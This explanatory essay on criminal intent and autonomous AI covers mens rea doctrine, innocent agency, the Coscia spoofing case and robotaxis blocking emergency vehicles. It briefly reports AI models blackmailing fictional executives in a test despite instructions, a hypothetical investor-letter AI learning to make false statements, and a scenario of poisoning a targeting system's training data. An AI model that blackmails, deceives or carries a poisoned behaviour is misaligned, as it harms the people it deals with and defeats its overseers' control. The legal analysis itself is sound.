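# Crimes of intent and autonomous AI: who can be guilty when the machine acts

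## What does a crime of intent require, and why is that hard to prove when a machine acts?

A person commits a crime of intent only by doing something forbidden with a particular state of mind. Murder is the standard example, but theft, fraud, perjury and criminal damage work the same way. Courts developed the rules for these crimes over centuries in which every defendant was a human or a company run by humans. Those rules fit autonomous systems badly. The software in a self-driving car chooses its own manoeuvres, and an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision) may break into a computer network that nobody told it to touch. Something forbidden has then happened that perhaps nobody intended, knew about or considered. How far criminal law still reaches such cases depends on what exactly a prosecutor has to prove.

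### Conduct and mind

Lawyers split an offence into two parts. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is the act, omission or result that the offence forbids. The mental element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that the prosecution must also prove.

Criminal damage has a conduct element and a mental element. If someone knocks down a neighbour's garden wall, the conduct element is the damage to another person's property. The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), the manual English judges use to direct juries, gives a standard formula for the mental element. The defendant must have either intended the damage or been aware of the risk of it and unreasonably taken that risk. A passer-by who trips and knocks the wall down causes the same damage but commits no offence.

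Child and Ormerod (2021), in *Chapter 3 Summary*, a digest from their criminal law textbook, describe many offences as a set of conduct elements, each with its own mental element. There must therefore be a mental element for the wall's ownership as well as its collapse, and a person who demolishes it in the honest belief that it is their own lacks the one for ownership. When a statute does not mention a state of mind, English courts presume that the prosecution must prove one unless the contrary is clear, according to Lexis+'s *State of mind*, a guide for practitioners.

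### The ladder of mental states

Criminal law ranks mental states by how blameworthy they are. English law developed its ranking largely through judges' decisions. In the United States, the clearest statement is section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drew up for state legislatures in 1962. The section has legal force only in states that enact it, as Pennsylvania did with little change except replacing "purposely" with "intentionally".

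| Mental state | English law | *Model Penal Code* |
|---|---|---|
| Intention ("purposely" in the Code) | The person acts in order to bring the result about. A jury may also find intention where the result was virtually certain and the person knew it. | The result is the person's conscious object. |
| Knowledge | The person knows that a relevant fact exists, such as the falsity of a statement made on oath. | The person is aware of the fact, or aware that the result is practically certain. |
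| Recklessness | The person is aware of a risk and takes it, unreasonably in the circumstances known to them. | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. |
| Negligence | The person falls below the standard of a reasonable person, whether or not they noticed any risk. | The person should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and missing it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. |
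| Strict liability | The prosecution need not prove a state of mind on at least one element. | "Absolute liability", for minor violations and for statutes that plainly impose it. |

Proof of a higher mental state satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a person who acts purposely also counts as reckless. If an offence does not specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness.

In the plain sense, people intend what they act to bring about, however poor their chances of success and whatever their motive. Intention is harder to define when a defendant foresaw a result but did not want it. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the case of a man who had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously, but the trial judge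 told the jury that they could still find the intention for murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Law Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and they substituted a conviction for manslaughter. Foresight supports a finding of intention only where the result was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realised this.

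Lord Steyn, who gave the leading speech, acknowledged that under this rule a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may escape a murder conviction, because he may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Similarly, someone can deploy an autonomous system knowing it could kill, yet not intend, in the legal sense, the death that follows. The gap is slightly wider under the *Model Penal Code*, where awareness that a result is practically certain counts as knowledge, which is not enough for an offence that requires purpose.

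The English test of recklessness comes from *R v G*, which the Law Lords decided in 2003. Lord Bingham's test requires that the defendant was aware of the risk. The Law Gazette's case digest, *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, gives the facts. Two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread to the shop and neighbouring buildings and did about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised the fire might spread, so under Lord Bingham's test they were not guilty.

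The two systems differ on how large the risk must be. The Judicial College advises judges that they need not qualify the word "risk", so in England awareness of a small risk can be enough if taking it was unreasonable. The American drafters required a substantial risk. English courts also treat defendants as aware of a danger if it crossed their minds and they pushed the thought away. That rule may matter to a developer who reads an alarming test result and decides not to look further.

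Unlike recklessness, negligence does not require awareness of a risk. The court compares the person's conduct with that of a reasonable person. Many of the more serious offences require more than negligence, and those are the ones that are hard to prove when a machine acts.

### Whose mind, and at what moment

The prosecution must prove that the same defendant committed the act and had the required state of mind. Special rules link accomplices to the people they help, and companies to the people who run them, but otherwise a court cannot combine one party's act with another's guilty mind. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, applied this to machines in *AI and the Law* (2025). To convict someone of perjury, the prosecution must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or did not believe it. When an AI system is involved, the question is still what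 the relevant person knew, not what the system "knew".

The two elements must also coincide, so the defendant must have the intention at the time of the conduct. According to the Judicial College, a defendant need not have planned anything in advance, and regretting the act afterwards does not undo the intention. If someone drinks to get "Dutch courage" for a crime, however, the jury looks at the intention they had when they started drinking.

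The intention must exist at the time of the conduct, and a programmer can meet this requirement even if the harm occurs long after their work is finished. In one of the Compendium's worked examples, the defendant pours paraffin through a letterbox and lights it. The jury considers what the defendant intended when pouring and lighting, even though the fire does the damage afterwards. For a programmer, the corresponding moment is when they write, approve or launch the software. A programmer who launches a car meaning it to demolish a particular wall next Tuesday therefore has the intention at the time of the conduct. Knowledge the programmer gains only on Wednesday cannot establish an intention at launch, but ignoring it could be a fresh omission if the law imposes a duty to act.

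So the delay is a smaller problem than what the person was thinking at that earlier moment, which is hard to prove. Juries ordinarily work out intention from what defendants did and said before, during and after the event. Under section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, they need not infer that a person foresaw a result merely because it was natural and probable. Even if a result was virtually certain, that does not prove intention, because the defendant must have realised that it was. If a flaw in a car's software made a collision inevitable, the prosecution would still need evidence, such as a test report or a message between colleagues, that a particular person had understood this.

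### Why the machine cannot be the defendant

An AI system cannot be prosecuted in England, even when the harmful choice came from its software. AI systems have no legal personality, and the Law Commission concludes that nobody can sue or prosecute them. The American *Model Penal Code* leads to the same result. It defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or unincorporated association, and an "act" as a bodily movement.

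Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, lists personhood, the capacity to act in the legal sense, and a guilty mind as the obstacles to convicting an AI agent. Athina Sachoulidou, in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024), adds a reason based on the purpose of punishment. Blame presupposes judgement and free will, and a convicted AI system would have "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked", a phrase lawyers first used about companies. Sachoulidou also argued that AI systems could do only one or a few specific tasks, which is no longer true of the leading ones. But the legal bar remains, because greater capability does not make a system a legal person.

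Legislatures and courts have granted legal personality to companies, to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand, so they could also grant it to AI systems. But even companies are an imperfect precedent because, as *Operational Agency* (2026) points out, corporate criminal liability still requires a culpable human whose intent the law can impute to the company.

### One wall and three cars

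Suppose first that a man who dislikes his neighbour steers his car into the neighbour's garden wall, intending to damage it. His conduct, the steering, coincides with his intention, so this is an ordinary case of criminal damage.

Now suppose he stands on the pavement and drives the same car into the same wall by remote control. This changes nothing of legal importance, because the car is a tool, as a brick would be, and his conduct is moving the controls.

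In the third version he owns a car that drives itself. He enters his home address and falls asleep. On the way, the software selects a path that avoids a parked van and goes through the neighbour's wall. The damage is the same, but a guilty mind is hard to find. The owner only entered an address. He did not want to damage anything and did not know that the car would. Unless he had reason to worry, for example because the car had clipped something on that corner before, he was not even aware of an unreasonable risk.

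The engineers acted months or years earlier, and none of them had heard of this wall. They did know, like anyone in the business, that cars of this kind sometimes misjudge things. Much of the legal argument about autonomous systems is about whether such general knowledge is enough, and for intention that is doubtful. Sachoulidou cites the German scholar Susanne Beck, who questions whether an abstract sense that damage is possible can support liability for an intentional offence. The Law Commission sees a similar problem in its example of a company whose AI sends false statements to investors. The company knew that the system was making statements but did not know of any particular one. A good reason to tie the test to the harm actually charged is that a firm with ten thousand cars on the road is virtually certain that one of them will some day damage somebody's property. If that certainty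 were enough, every manufacturer of ordinary cars would be an intentional wrongdoer.

Recklessness looks more promising for a prosecutor. It requires awareness of a risk, and few engineers could deny that they were aware of one. The dispute would then be over whether taking that risk was unreasonable, and a defendant who had tested the car thoroughly and found no problems would have a strong argument that it was not.

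A person sitting in the car is easier to blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Operational Agency* recounts that prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the safety driver. The paper treats this as part of a pattern in which the nearest person is blamed, regardless of how much control that person had. There is still some case for holding a safety driver responsible, since the driver's whole job is to watch and intervene. Sachoulidou accepts that a supervisor with a legal duty to do this can be liable, but warns that passive monitoring and lack of time may leave such a person without meaningful control. The sleeping owner of the third car has not taken on that job.

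### The responsibility gap

If nobody connected with the third car had the required state of mind, the broken wall is an example of a responsibility gap, a harmful act for which no person or company meets the conditions of liability. Krook traces the term to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, who argued that manufacturers cannot foresee what a learning machine will do and so lack the control that would justify holding them responsible. According to Krook, the same reasoning excuses users, who cannot predict how an agent will carry out their instructions. That goes too far as a statement of criminal law, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a person can be aware of a risk without being able to predict the event.

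The Law Commission thinks autonomy could create "liability gaps" but will not necessarily do so. It expects them mostly around highly autonomous and adaptive systems, and it identifies several sources besides the mental element. If nobody can explain a system's output, prosecutors may be unable to show that a defendant's conduct caused it. A defendant may argue that the system's unexpected behaviour broke the chain of causation. Many firms may have contributed to the product, from the supplier of training data to the company that sold it.

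The Commission's main example comes from civil law. A domestic robot injures an infant while cleaning, even though its makers tested it exhaustively and designed it to avoid harming people. The law of negligence does not require the makers to have foreseen exactly how the injury would happen, and some injury to a small child is a foreseeable risk of putting a robot in a home. The makers could still escape liability, because people who took all reasonable precautions have not breached their duty.

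According to the Commission, such a gap need not be a defect in the law. Plenty of harm that people do leads to no civil claim, and only certain conduct is criminal, so a gap is neither unique to AI nor automatically wrong. It matters if leaving it open defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability. Sachoulidou takes a similar view of causation, arguing that convicting the human "in the loop" on an over-simplified account of cause would violate the principle that punishment requires guilt. Sachoulidou thinks it is better to admit a gap, because criminal law is fragmentary and punishes only selected wrongs, but still calls for legislation.

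*The risks of autonomous machines* argues that responsibility gaps do not exist, because either the harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. That may be right about moral blame, but it does not settle the legal position, because a designer who deserves some indirect blame may still have lacked any state of mind that an offence requires.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is more concerned than the Commission. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it found the law that applies to AI patchy and confused, with gaps that will leave people harmed and without redress, and it wants those best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. Redress can also come from outside the criminal courts. In October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation, *Product liability*, which provisionally proposes counting software and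 AI systems as "products", for which producers owe compensation for defects without proof of fault. If Parliament enacted such a rule, the neighbour with the broken wall could have a claim against the car's maker without showing that anyone had a guilty mind, but there would still be nobody to convict of criminal damage.

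## Can a person's own intent be carried out through an AI system?

A person's own intent can be carried out through an AI system. The legal question is fairly easy when the person sets the system to do exactly what the offence forbids, as when a programmer launches a car to demolish a particular wall. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) imagine someone who builds an AI to steal financial information by mimicking a bank's website. The builder may never learn the victims' names, but built the system to steal from them. The question is harder when a person chooses only the goal and the system finds the method.

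### Innocent agents and instruments

Long before computers, the common law developed the doctrine of innocent agency for people who commit crimes through someone who has no idea what is going on. Normally, a person who knowingly does a forbidden act is the principal offender, and whoever put them up to it is an accomplice. Under innocent agency, the law treats the person behind the act as the principal. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article in Bar News, the journal of the New South Wales barristers, takes its account of the doctrine from *Pinkstone v R*, a 2004 decision of Australia's High Court. For example, a defendant might induce a young child to do the forbidden act, or import drugs through an airline that knows nothing about them.

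A machine fits this pattern easily, because it cannot be a rival defendant. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, made it the starting point of an influential scheme of three models:

- Under perpetration via another, the AI system is an innocent agent, and the offender is the programmer or user who had the mental element.
- Under natural-probable-consequence liability, programmers and users answer for an offence they did not plan if it was a natural and probable consequence of their conduct.
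- Under direct liability, the AI system is itself the offender, which current law rules out.

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, thinks that even comparing an AI system to an innocent agent goes too far. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers crimes committed "through another person", and an AI system is not a person. In Coco's view, the system is literally an instrument, so the human commits the crime directly. He adds that the distinction makes little difference, because the human counts as a perpetrator either way. Treating the system as an instrument does mean that a court need not ask how much the machine understood.

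One of Coco's scenarios shows how a person could carry out their intent through an AI system that someone else deploys. A cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the data an enemy state uses to train its targeting system, so that the system mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. Unaware of this, the enemy's forces deploy the system and hit civilians. Although the specialist did not own the weapon, launch it or choose the day, Coco treats corrupting the data as equivalent to pulling a trigger, assuming that it counts as an "attack" in law.

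### The trading program in *United States v. Coscia*

Prosecutors in Chicago proved a case of this kind against Michael Coscia, a commodities trader. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017), he was the first trader convicted under the federal ban on spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. Traders routinely and lawfully cancel orders, so the offence depends on what the trader intended when placing the order.

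In 2011 Coscia hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write software that traded futures in fractions of a second. To buy at a low price, the program placed a small buy order a little below the going price, then several large sell orders. Other traders took the large orders as a sign of heavy selling, and the price slipped until somebody accepted the small order. The program then withdrew the large orders and used the same trick in reverse to sell, at a higher price, what it had just bought.

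No person placed or cancelled any of these orders individually, so the prosecution had to prove Coscia's intent from what he had asked for beforehand. The design of the program was the best evidence. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or once someone had filled the small order, or if anyone began to fill the large orders. That last rule is very hard to explain innocently, since a trader who wants to sell does not withdraw when a buyer appears. The trading records were consistent with the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about a third of Coscia's small orders but fewer than one in a thousand of the large ones. Park testified that the large orders were meant to work like a decoy.

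The jury convicted Coscia on six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Coscia argued that his orders were real ones that anybody could have accepted, and that honest traders also use software that cancels orders automatically. In August 2017 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the conviction. It held that an honest trader intends an order to be filled unless some later condition is met, whereas Coscia never wanted anybody to fill his large orders. The court also rejected his constitutional challenge to the spoofing ban. Cleary Gottlieb describes the decision as the first guidance from a federal appeals court on the ban's scope.

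The case was this clear partly because the program had so little freedom. Every rule in it corresponded to something Coscia wanted, and Park, who wrote the rules, could explain them to a jury. A trading system trained only to make money might learn by trial and error to place large orders and withdraw them. Its orders might look the same as Coscia's, but a prosecutor would have no cancellation rule to read out and no programmer to explain it. Nobody would have intended to cancel the orders when the system placed them. That could change once the trader studied the records, understood the pattern and kept the system running.

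### Loosening the link

Suppose a farmer owns a digger that drives itself and plans its own work. If he tells it to knock down his neighbour's wall, he intends the damage.

Suppose instead that he tells it to clear a straight track from his barn to the road, knowing that the wall is in the way. He doesn't want to damage the wall, but the damage is virtually certain and he knows it, so under *Woollin* an English jury may find that he intended it. Under the *Model Penal Code* he would have knowledge but not purpose. International law is close to the English position. The Rome Statute counts people as intending a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Coco notes that some scholars would apply this to someone who takes an AI system trained in one environment and uses it in another where it predictably fails.

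In the next case, the farmer asks for a track and leaves the route to the digger. Several routes would do, some of them through the wall, and he has seen the machine ignore boundaries before. He foresees the damage only as a possibility, so he ordinarily no longer intends it. He is still reckless if the risk was an unreasonable one to take, which is enough for criminal damage but would not be enough for an offence such as murder. If he adds "go through the wall if you have to", he has accepted the damage should it prove necessary, and courts generally treat a conditional intention as an intention. People who tell an AI agent to do whatever it takes come close to this, although a jury might well take the phrase as a figure of speech.

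The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors. The system sends false statements because it has learned that they are more likely to persuade people to invest. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly, so the prosecution does not need to show that anyone at the company knew a particular statement was false, only that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and took it unreasonably. The Commission thinks this could be difficult to prove if the risk looked remote, given how the company had developed, trained and deployed the system.

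I doubt that it will stay difficult for long.

The Commission's paper reports that AI models routinely produce plausible falsehoods, and describes a test in which some of sixteen leading models blackmailed fictional executives, even when told not to. As such findings become more widely known, it becomes harder for a company to claim that its managers never considered the risk. The company can still argue that taking the risk was reasonable.

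Finally, suppose the farmer tells the digger to sweep leaves in the yard, and it crosses two fields and flattens the wall. If nobody foresaw anything of the kind, nobody intended the damage, knew it would happen or was reckless about it. Someone could be negligent only if a reasonable person would have seen the danger. Nerantzi and Sartor (2025), in *Crimes without criminals*, use the term "hard AI crime" for harmful acts that no human planned or could have foreseen. Abbott and Sarch use it more broadly, to include cases in which somebody may have been at fault but nobody can practicably trace the harm to them. Their example is a program that buys necessities for student rooms. It starts by buying only from Amazon, learns from its users that other sites are cheaper and that people interpret "necessities" broadly, and ends up ordering Ecstasy.

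The programmer and the user may fall at different points on this scale. A user who knows the local conditions can foresee a result that the programmer could not, while the programmer is better placed to foresee the result of a defect in the code. Marta Bo argues that the criminal responsibility of programmers of autonomous cars and weapons depends on whether they had control over the technology, and that risks inherent in its use may allow them to escape liability.

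### Hallevy's shortcut

The natural-probable-consequence model, which comes from American accomplice law, would fill much of this gap. When a burglar has assaulted a householder, some courts have convicted the lookout of the assault as well, on the ground that it was a natural and probable consequence of the burglary. According to Bar News, Hallevy extends the idea to programmers and users who are deeply involved in an AI system's daily activities but do not intend any offence.

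The objection to this model is that it allows people to be convicted of crimes of intent on proof of negligence. Asking whether a result was natural and probable is, in effect, asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Bar News likens the model to criminal negligence, and gives manslaughter as an offence for which a programmer might be liable. But a prosecutor can already charge manslaughter by negligence without the model. The model makes a difference only for offences that require more than negligence, and it removes that requirement. English law takes the opposite approach. Under the 1967 Act, a jury need not infer even foresight from the fact that a result was natural and probable.

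The model is easier to justify when the defendant set out to commit a crime. Suppose a fraudster tells an AI agent to trick pensioners out of their savings, and the agent blackmails one of them. Like the lookout, the fraudster had a guilty mind from the start, though not about blackmail. But the analogy is incomplete, because the lookout is liable for an assault that the burglar committed. Nobody has committed blackmail here, since the agent cannot commit offences.

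### What the offence forbids

How far a person can carry out their intent through a machine also depends on the offence's conduct element. Some offences forbid a consequence, some particular conduct, and some a state of affairs.

Murder and criminal damage are consequence offences. They forbid causing a death or damaging property, and it hardly matters what means the defendant uses, whether a hammer or a digger. Apart from the mental element, the main dispute is about causation.

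Perjury, dangerous driving and spoofing are conduct offences, so the prosecution must show that the defendant did the specified act. This was easy in *Coscia* because the orders were the defendant's own, even though software sent them. In the investor example, the Law Commission has to assume that the company "made" the statements its system wrote, which is reasonable for a firm that put the system in charge of its correspondence. It is less obvious that a passenger asleep in a self-driving car is driving it, and a witness cannot have a machine take the oath for them.

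Possession of illegal drugs is a state-of-affairs offence. A machine may bring the situation about, but what counts is the person's state of mind while it lasts. Abbott and Sarch describe a 2015 art project called Random Darknet Shopper. Each week the program received $100 in bitcoin to spend on an online marketplace, and the seller shipped the purchase to a Swiss gallery, which exhibited it. The purchases included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. The prosecutor accepted that possessing the drug had been a reasonable means of provoking public debate. Once the pills were on display, whether anyone had foreseen the purchase no longer mattered for possession. Similarly, a student who opens an unexpected parcel of Ecstasy from the shopping program and keeps it can be guilty of possession, even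 if nobody is guilty of buying it.

### Which routes to liability accept less than intent

International criminal law, under which courts try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, has an unusually detailed list of the ways a person can be party to a crime, known as modes of liability. Coco examines which of these could apply to the people behind an AI system. The modes differ considerably in the mental state they require and in whether they require another human offender.

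| Mode of liability | Mental state | Must another person commit a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual perpetration | At the ICC, normally intent, including awareness that the result will occur in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. | No |
| Joint perpetration (ICC) | The mental element of the crime, and awareness that the shared plan will result in it | No, but at least two people must share the plan |
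| Extended joint criminal enterprise | Intent for the planned crime; a further crime need only be a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan | Yes |
| Instigation | Knowledge that the conduct will influence the offender; for some tribunals, awareness of a substantial likelihood of crime | Yes |
| Aiding and abetting | At the ICC, the purpose of facilitating the crime; for other tribunals, knowledge of assisting it | Yes |
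| Superior responsibility | For military commanders at the ICC, that they knew or should have known | Yes, a subordinate |

Most forms of liability that require less than intent apply only if another person commits a crime. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians and no human had the required state of mind, there is no crime for anyone to have aided, instigated or failed to prevent. Coco also doubts that a weapon can be a commander's "subordinate". He is not persuaded by attempts to solve the problem with extended joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that resembles Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model. The Rome Statute does not include extended joint criminal enterprise, and its basis in customary law is contested.

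These routes are more useful when another person acts on the machine's output. In one of Coco's scenarios, an intelligence officer oversees the development of a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, knowing how it could be misused. The government then uses the results to detain members of the flagged group. People carried out the detentions, so there is a crime to assist. The officer's guilt for aiding it depends on whether the court requires a purpose to facilitate the crime or only knowledge.

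Individual perpetration is the main exception, because it can apply to a person who acts through a machine alone and, for some crimes before some courts, requires only recklessness. In Coco's example, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city although it has previously mistaken civilians for combatants, and it destroys a school. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach, the general could be convicted as a perpetrator. Under the ICC's default rule, the prosecution would have to show he was aware that such a strike would occur in the ordinary course of events, and a record of occasional errors may not prove that. The case against him would be stronger if he watched the weapon begin to attack civilians, had a duty to stop it and deliberately let it continue, because he could no longer claim not to know what it would do. Coco regards this as perpetration by omission.

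## If a driverless car blocks a fire engine, is anyone guilty of wilful obstruction?

On 8 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of the vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. It had documented vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases" and pointed out that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail.

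In the early hours of 1 March 2026, a gunman in Austin, Texas, killed three people and injured 15 others. A Waymo robotaxi picking up a passenger nearby stopped sideways in the road partway through a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo's staff and got in after about 30 seconds. He took nearly another minute to disengage the self-driving system and drive the car into a garage. The ambulance looked for another route, and local officials told reporters that the episode had not significantly hindered the emergency response (Texas Tribune, 2026).

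On 28 May a gas explosion and fire at an apartment building in Dallas killed three people. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* describes body-camera footage of deputy constable Jonathan Banda shouting at an empty Waymo that partly blocked the fire engines' route. A remote employee told him that the system "seems to be having a minor issue", and eventually unlocked the car so he could drive it away. Waymo, however, says that the car was completing a three-point turn and that other vehicles passed freely throughout.

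Three weeks later, an empty vehicle run by Zoox, another robotaxi company, entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard and then reversed under the guidance of a remote worker. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox gives the incident as its reason for recalling the software on 105 vehicles.

The incident that drew the most attention happened in early November on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, holding back cars while a crew cleared debris, when somebody filmed a driverless Waymo edging towards a gap beside the patrol cars. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the officers closed the gap and the Waymo dropped back into line. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited the incident when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. According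 to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, the department also cited a May incident in a construction zone and found that the steps Waymo had taken since then were not enough.

The federal response has been milder. In its letter, NHTSA summoned developers to meetings by the end of July to present their solutions. In mid-July, Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that the agency had not opened a safety investigation into the issue and that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company for something that can send a human driver to jail.

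### The offences

England has no single offence of blocking a fire engine, and a prosecutor would have to choose between three statutes.

Section 89(2) of the Police Act 1996 protects constables and people assisting them, so it applies to a blocked fire engine only if the car also hinders a police officer, such as one trying to clear the road, as Banda was. Section 137 of the Highways Act 1980 protects everyone's passage along the road.

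The *Emergency Workers (Obstruction) Act 2006* fits best, since it covers fire crews on their way to an emergency. Police Professional's *HOC 3/2007 The Emergency Workers (Obstruction) Act 2006* (2007) notes that the Act leaves out the police because the 1996 Act already covers them. Under section 3, the obstruction need not be physical, and action directed only at a vehicle is enough. The emergency need not be real if the crew reasonably believe that it is or may be.

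California's nearest equivalent is section 148 of its Penal Code, and a companion section, 148.2, deals specifically with firefighters.

| Offence | What it forbids | Word for the state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police Act 1996, s. 89(2) | Obstructing a constable "in the execution of his duty", or a person assisting one | "wilfully" | One month in prison, a fine of £1,000, or both |
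| Highways Act 1980, s. 137 | Obstructing free passage along a highway, without lawful authority or excuse | "wilfully" | A fine, prison (since 2022), or both |
| Emergency Workers (Obstruction) Act 2006, s. 1 | Obstructing or hindering fire crews and certain other emergency workers who are responding to an emergency, without reasonable excuse | None | A fine |
| California Penal Code, s. 148(a)(1) | Resisting, delaying or obstructing a public officer, peace officer or emergency medical technician at work | "willfully" | One year in jail, a fine of $1,000, or both |

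### What "wilful" means

"Wilful" means deliberate, but it is not obvious whether the defendant must intend to obstruct someone or only intend the act that causes the obstruction. English courts have given different answers for obstructing roads and for obstructing police officers.

The leading case on roads is *Arrowsmith v Jenkins* (1963). Pat Arrowsmith, a peace campaigner, addressed a public meeting in a street in Bootle, and the crowd blocked the road. The High Court upheld her conviction even though she believed she was entitled to speak there. It held that people obstruct a highway wilfully if, by an exercise of free will, they do or fail to do something that causes an obstruction or makes one continue. They need not want the road blocked or know that blocking it is unlawful.

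The test is harder to satisfy when the person obstructed is a police officer. In *Rice v Connolly* (1966), police stopped a man, and he refused to give them his full name and address or go with them to a police box. The High Court quashed his conviction for wilful obstruction. It defined obstruction broadly, as making it more difficult for the police to carry out their duties, but held that "wilfully" meant both intentionally and without lawful excuse. The man had no legal duty to answer, so he had a lawful excuse for not answering.

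*Lewis v Cox* (1985) dealt with what the defendant must intend. Cox's friend was under arrest in the back of a police van. Cox opened the van's door to ask where the police were taking him, and opened it again after an officer had shut it, so the driver could not set off. The magistrates acquitted Cox because he had only wanted to ask a question. The High Court held that they were wrong, because Cox intended to hold up the van and his reason for doing so did not matter.

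The High Court restated this test in *Metcalf v Crown Prosecution Service* (2015), which concerned a man in Bradford who kept getting between two officers and the man they had arrested. The prosecution must prove that the officer was carrying out a duty, and that the defendant prevented the officer from doing so or made it more difficult "with the necessary intent".

Suppose a man leaves his van across a lane while he has lunch, and a police car chasing a burglar cannot get past. He parked there deliberately, so under *Arrowsmith* he has wilfully obstructed the highway, but not the police, because he never meant to hinder them.

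California's rule is closer to *Arrowsmith*. Section 7 of the Penal Code defines "willfully" as a purpose or willingness to do the act or make the omission, and requires no intent to break the law or injure anyone. Section 148 also requires that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the other person was an officer performing a duty. The Waymo on Interstate 280 arguably made the officers' work harder, because patrol cars had to close a gap in front of it. A prosecutor would still need to identify someone who was willing for the car to enter the gap.

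All these readings of "wilful" assume that someone chose to act or not to act. When software halts a car across a street, no one may have made such a choice, even under the broad test for highways. The owner of an ordinary car that breaks down in the road has not obstructed it wilfully, and an unexpected software fault seems much the same.

The 2006 Act may avoid this difficulty because it omits the word "wilfully", which Parliament used in the Police Act. A prosecutor could argue that the omission was deliberate and that the defence of reasonable excuse protects the innocent well enough. A defendant would rely on the courts' presumption in favour of a mental element. Under Scotland's equivalent, the *Emergency Workers (Scotland) Act 2005*, a person commits the offence only if they know or ought to know that the other person is acting as an emergency worker, and "ought to know" is a negligence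 standard. The English Act has no such clause. A prosecutor could cite this as a sign that even negligence is unnecessary, and a defendant could cite it as a gap that the presumption should fill.

### One fire engine, five possible defendants

Suppose a driverless taxi is turning round in a narrow street in an English town when a fire engine comes towards it. The software detects the siren and stops the car. That would be sensible in most streets, but here the car is lying across the road. There is a passenger in the back, and a constable is trying to clear the way. The fire engine loses five minutes and a house burns down. Something similar has happened in San Francisco, where Mariano Elias of the fire department told ABC7 San Francisco (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026) that engines have ended up "nose to nose" with a Waymo that stopped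 for the siren.

**The passenger** knows what is happening but can do little about it. Booking a taxi is a deliberate act, but a court would not accept that it put the car across the road. English criminal law generally punishes a failure to act only where there was a duty to act, and a passenger has no duty to move a car that somebody else operates. Often the passenger could not move it anyway. In May 2026 a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade along Highway 101 near San Francisco drove through the cones of a construction zone and sped up while he could only sit there, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

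The passenger is therefore not guilty of any of these offences. That would change if they deliberately kept the car in place, for example by refusing to get out of the front seat when the constable needed to drive. *Lewis v Cox* would then apply almost exactly, even if the passenger's only motive was to finish a phone call.

**The remote assistant** is an employee who helps when a car's software cannot work out what to do. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey used answers from seven US companies to report that assistants generally advise the software and do not steer, brake or accelerate. Waymo's cars can reject the advice. Tesla is an exception because its assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

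Before anyone contacts the remote assistant, there is almost nothing to charge them with, because they did not stop the car and do not know that it is in the way. A contract of employment can create a duty to act that the criminal law will enforce. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), the court convicted a railway gatekeeper of manslaughter after he went to lunch, leaving the gate of a level crossing open, and a train killed a man on the crossing. The court rejected his argument that he owed a duty only to his employer. A court might find that a remote assistant has a similar duty, but wilful obstruction, unlike manslaughter by negligence, would require the assistant to know that the fire engine was there.

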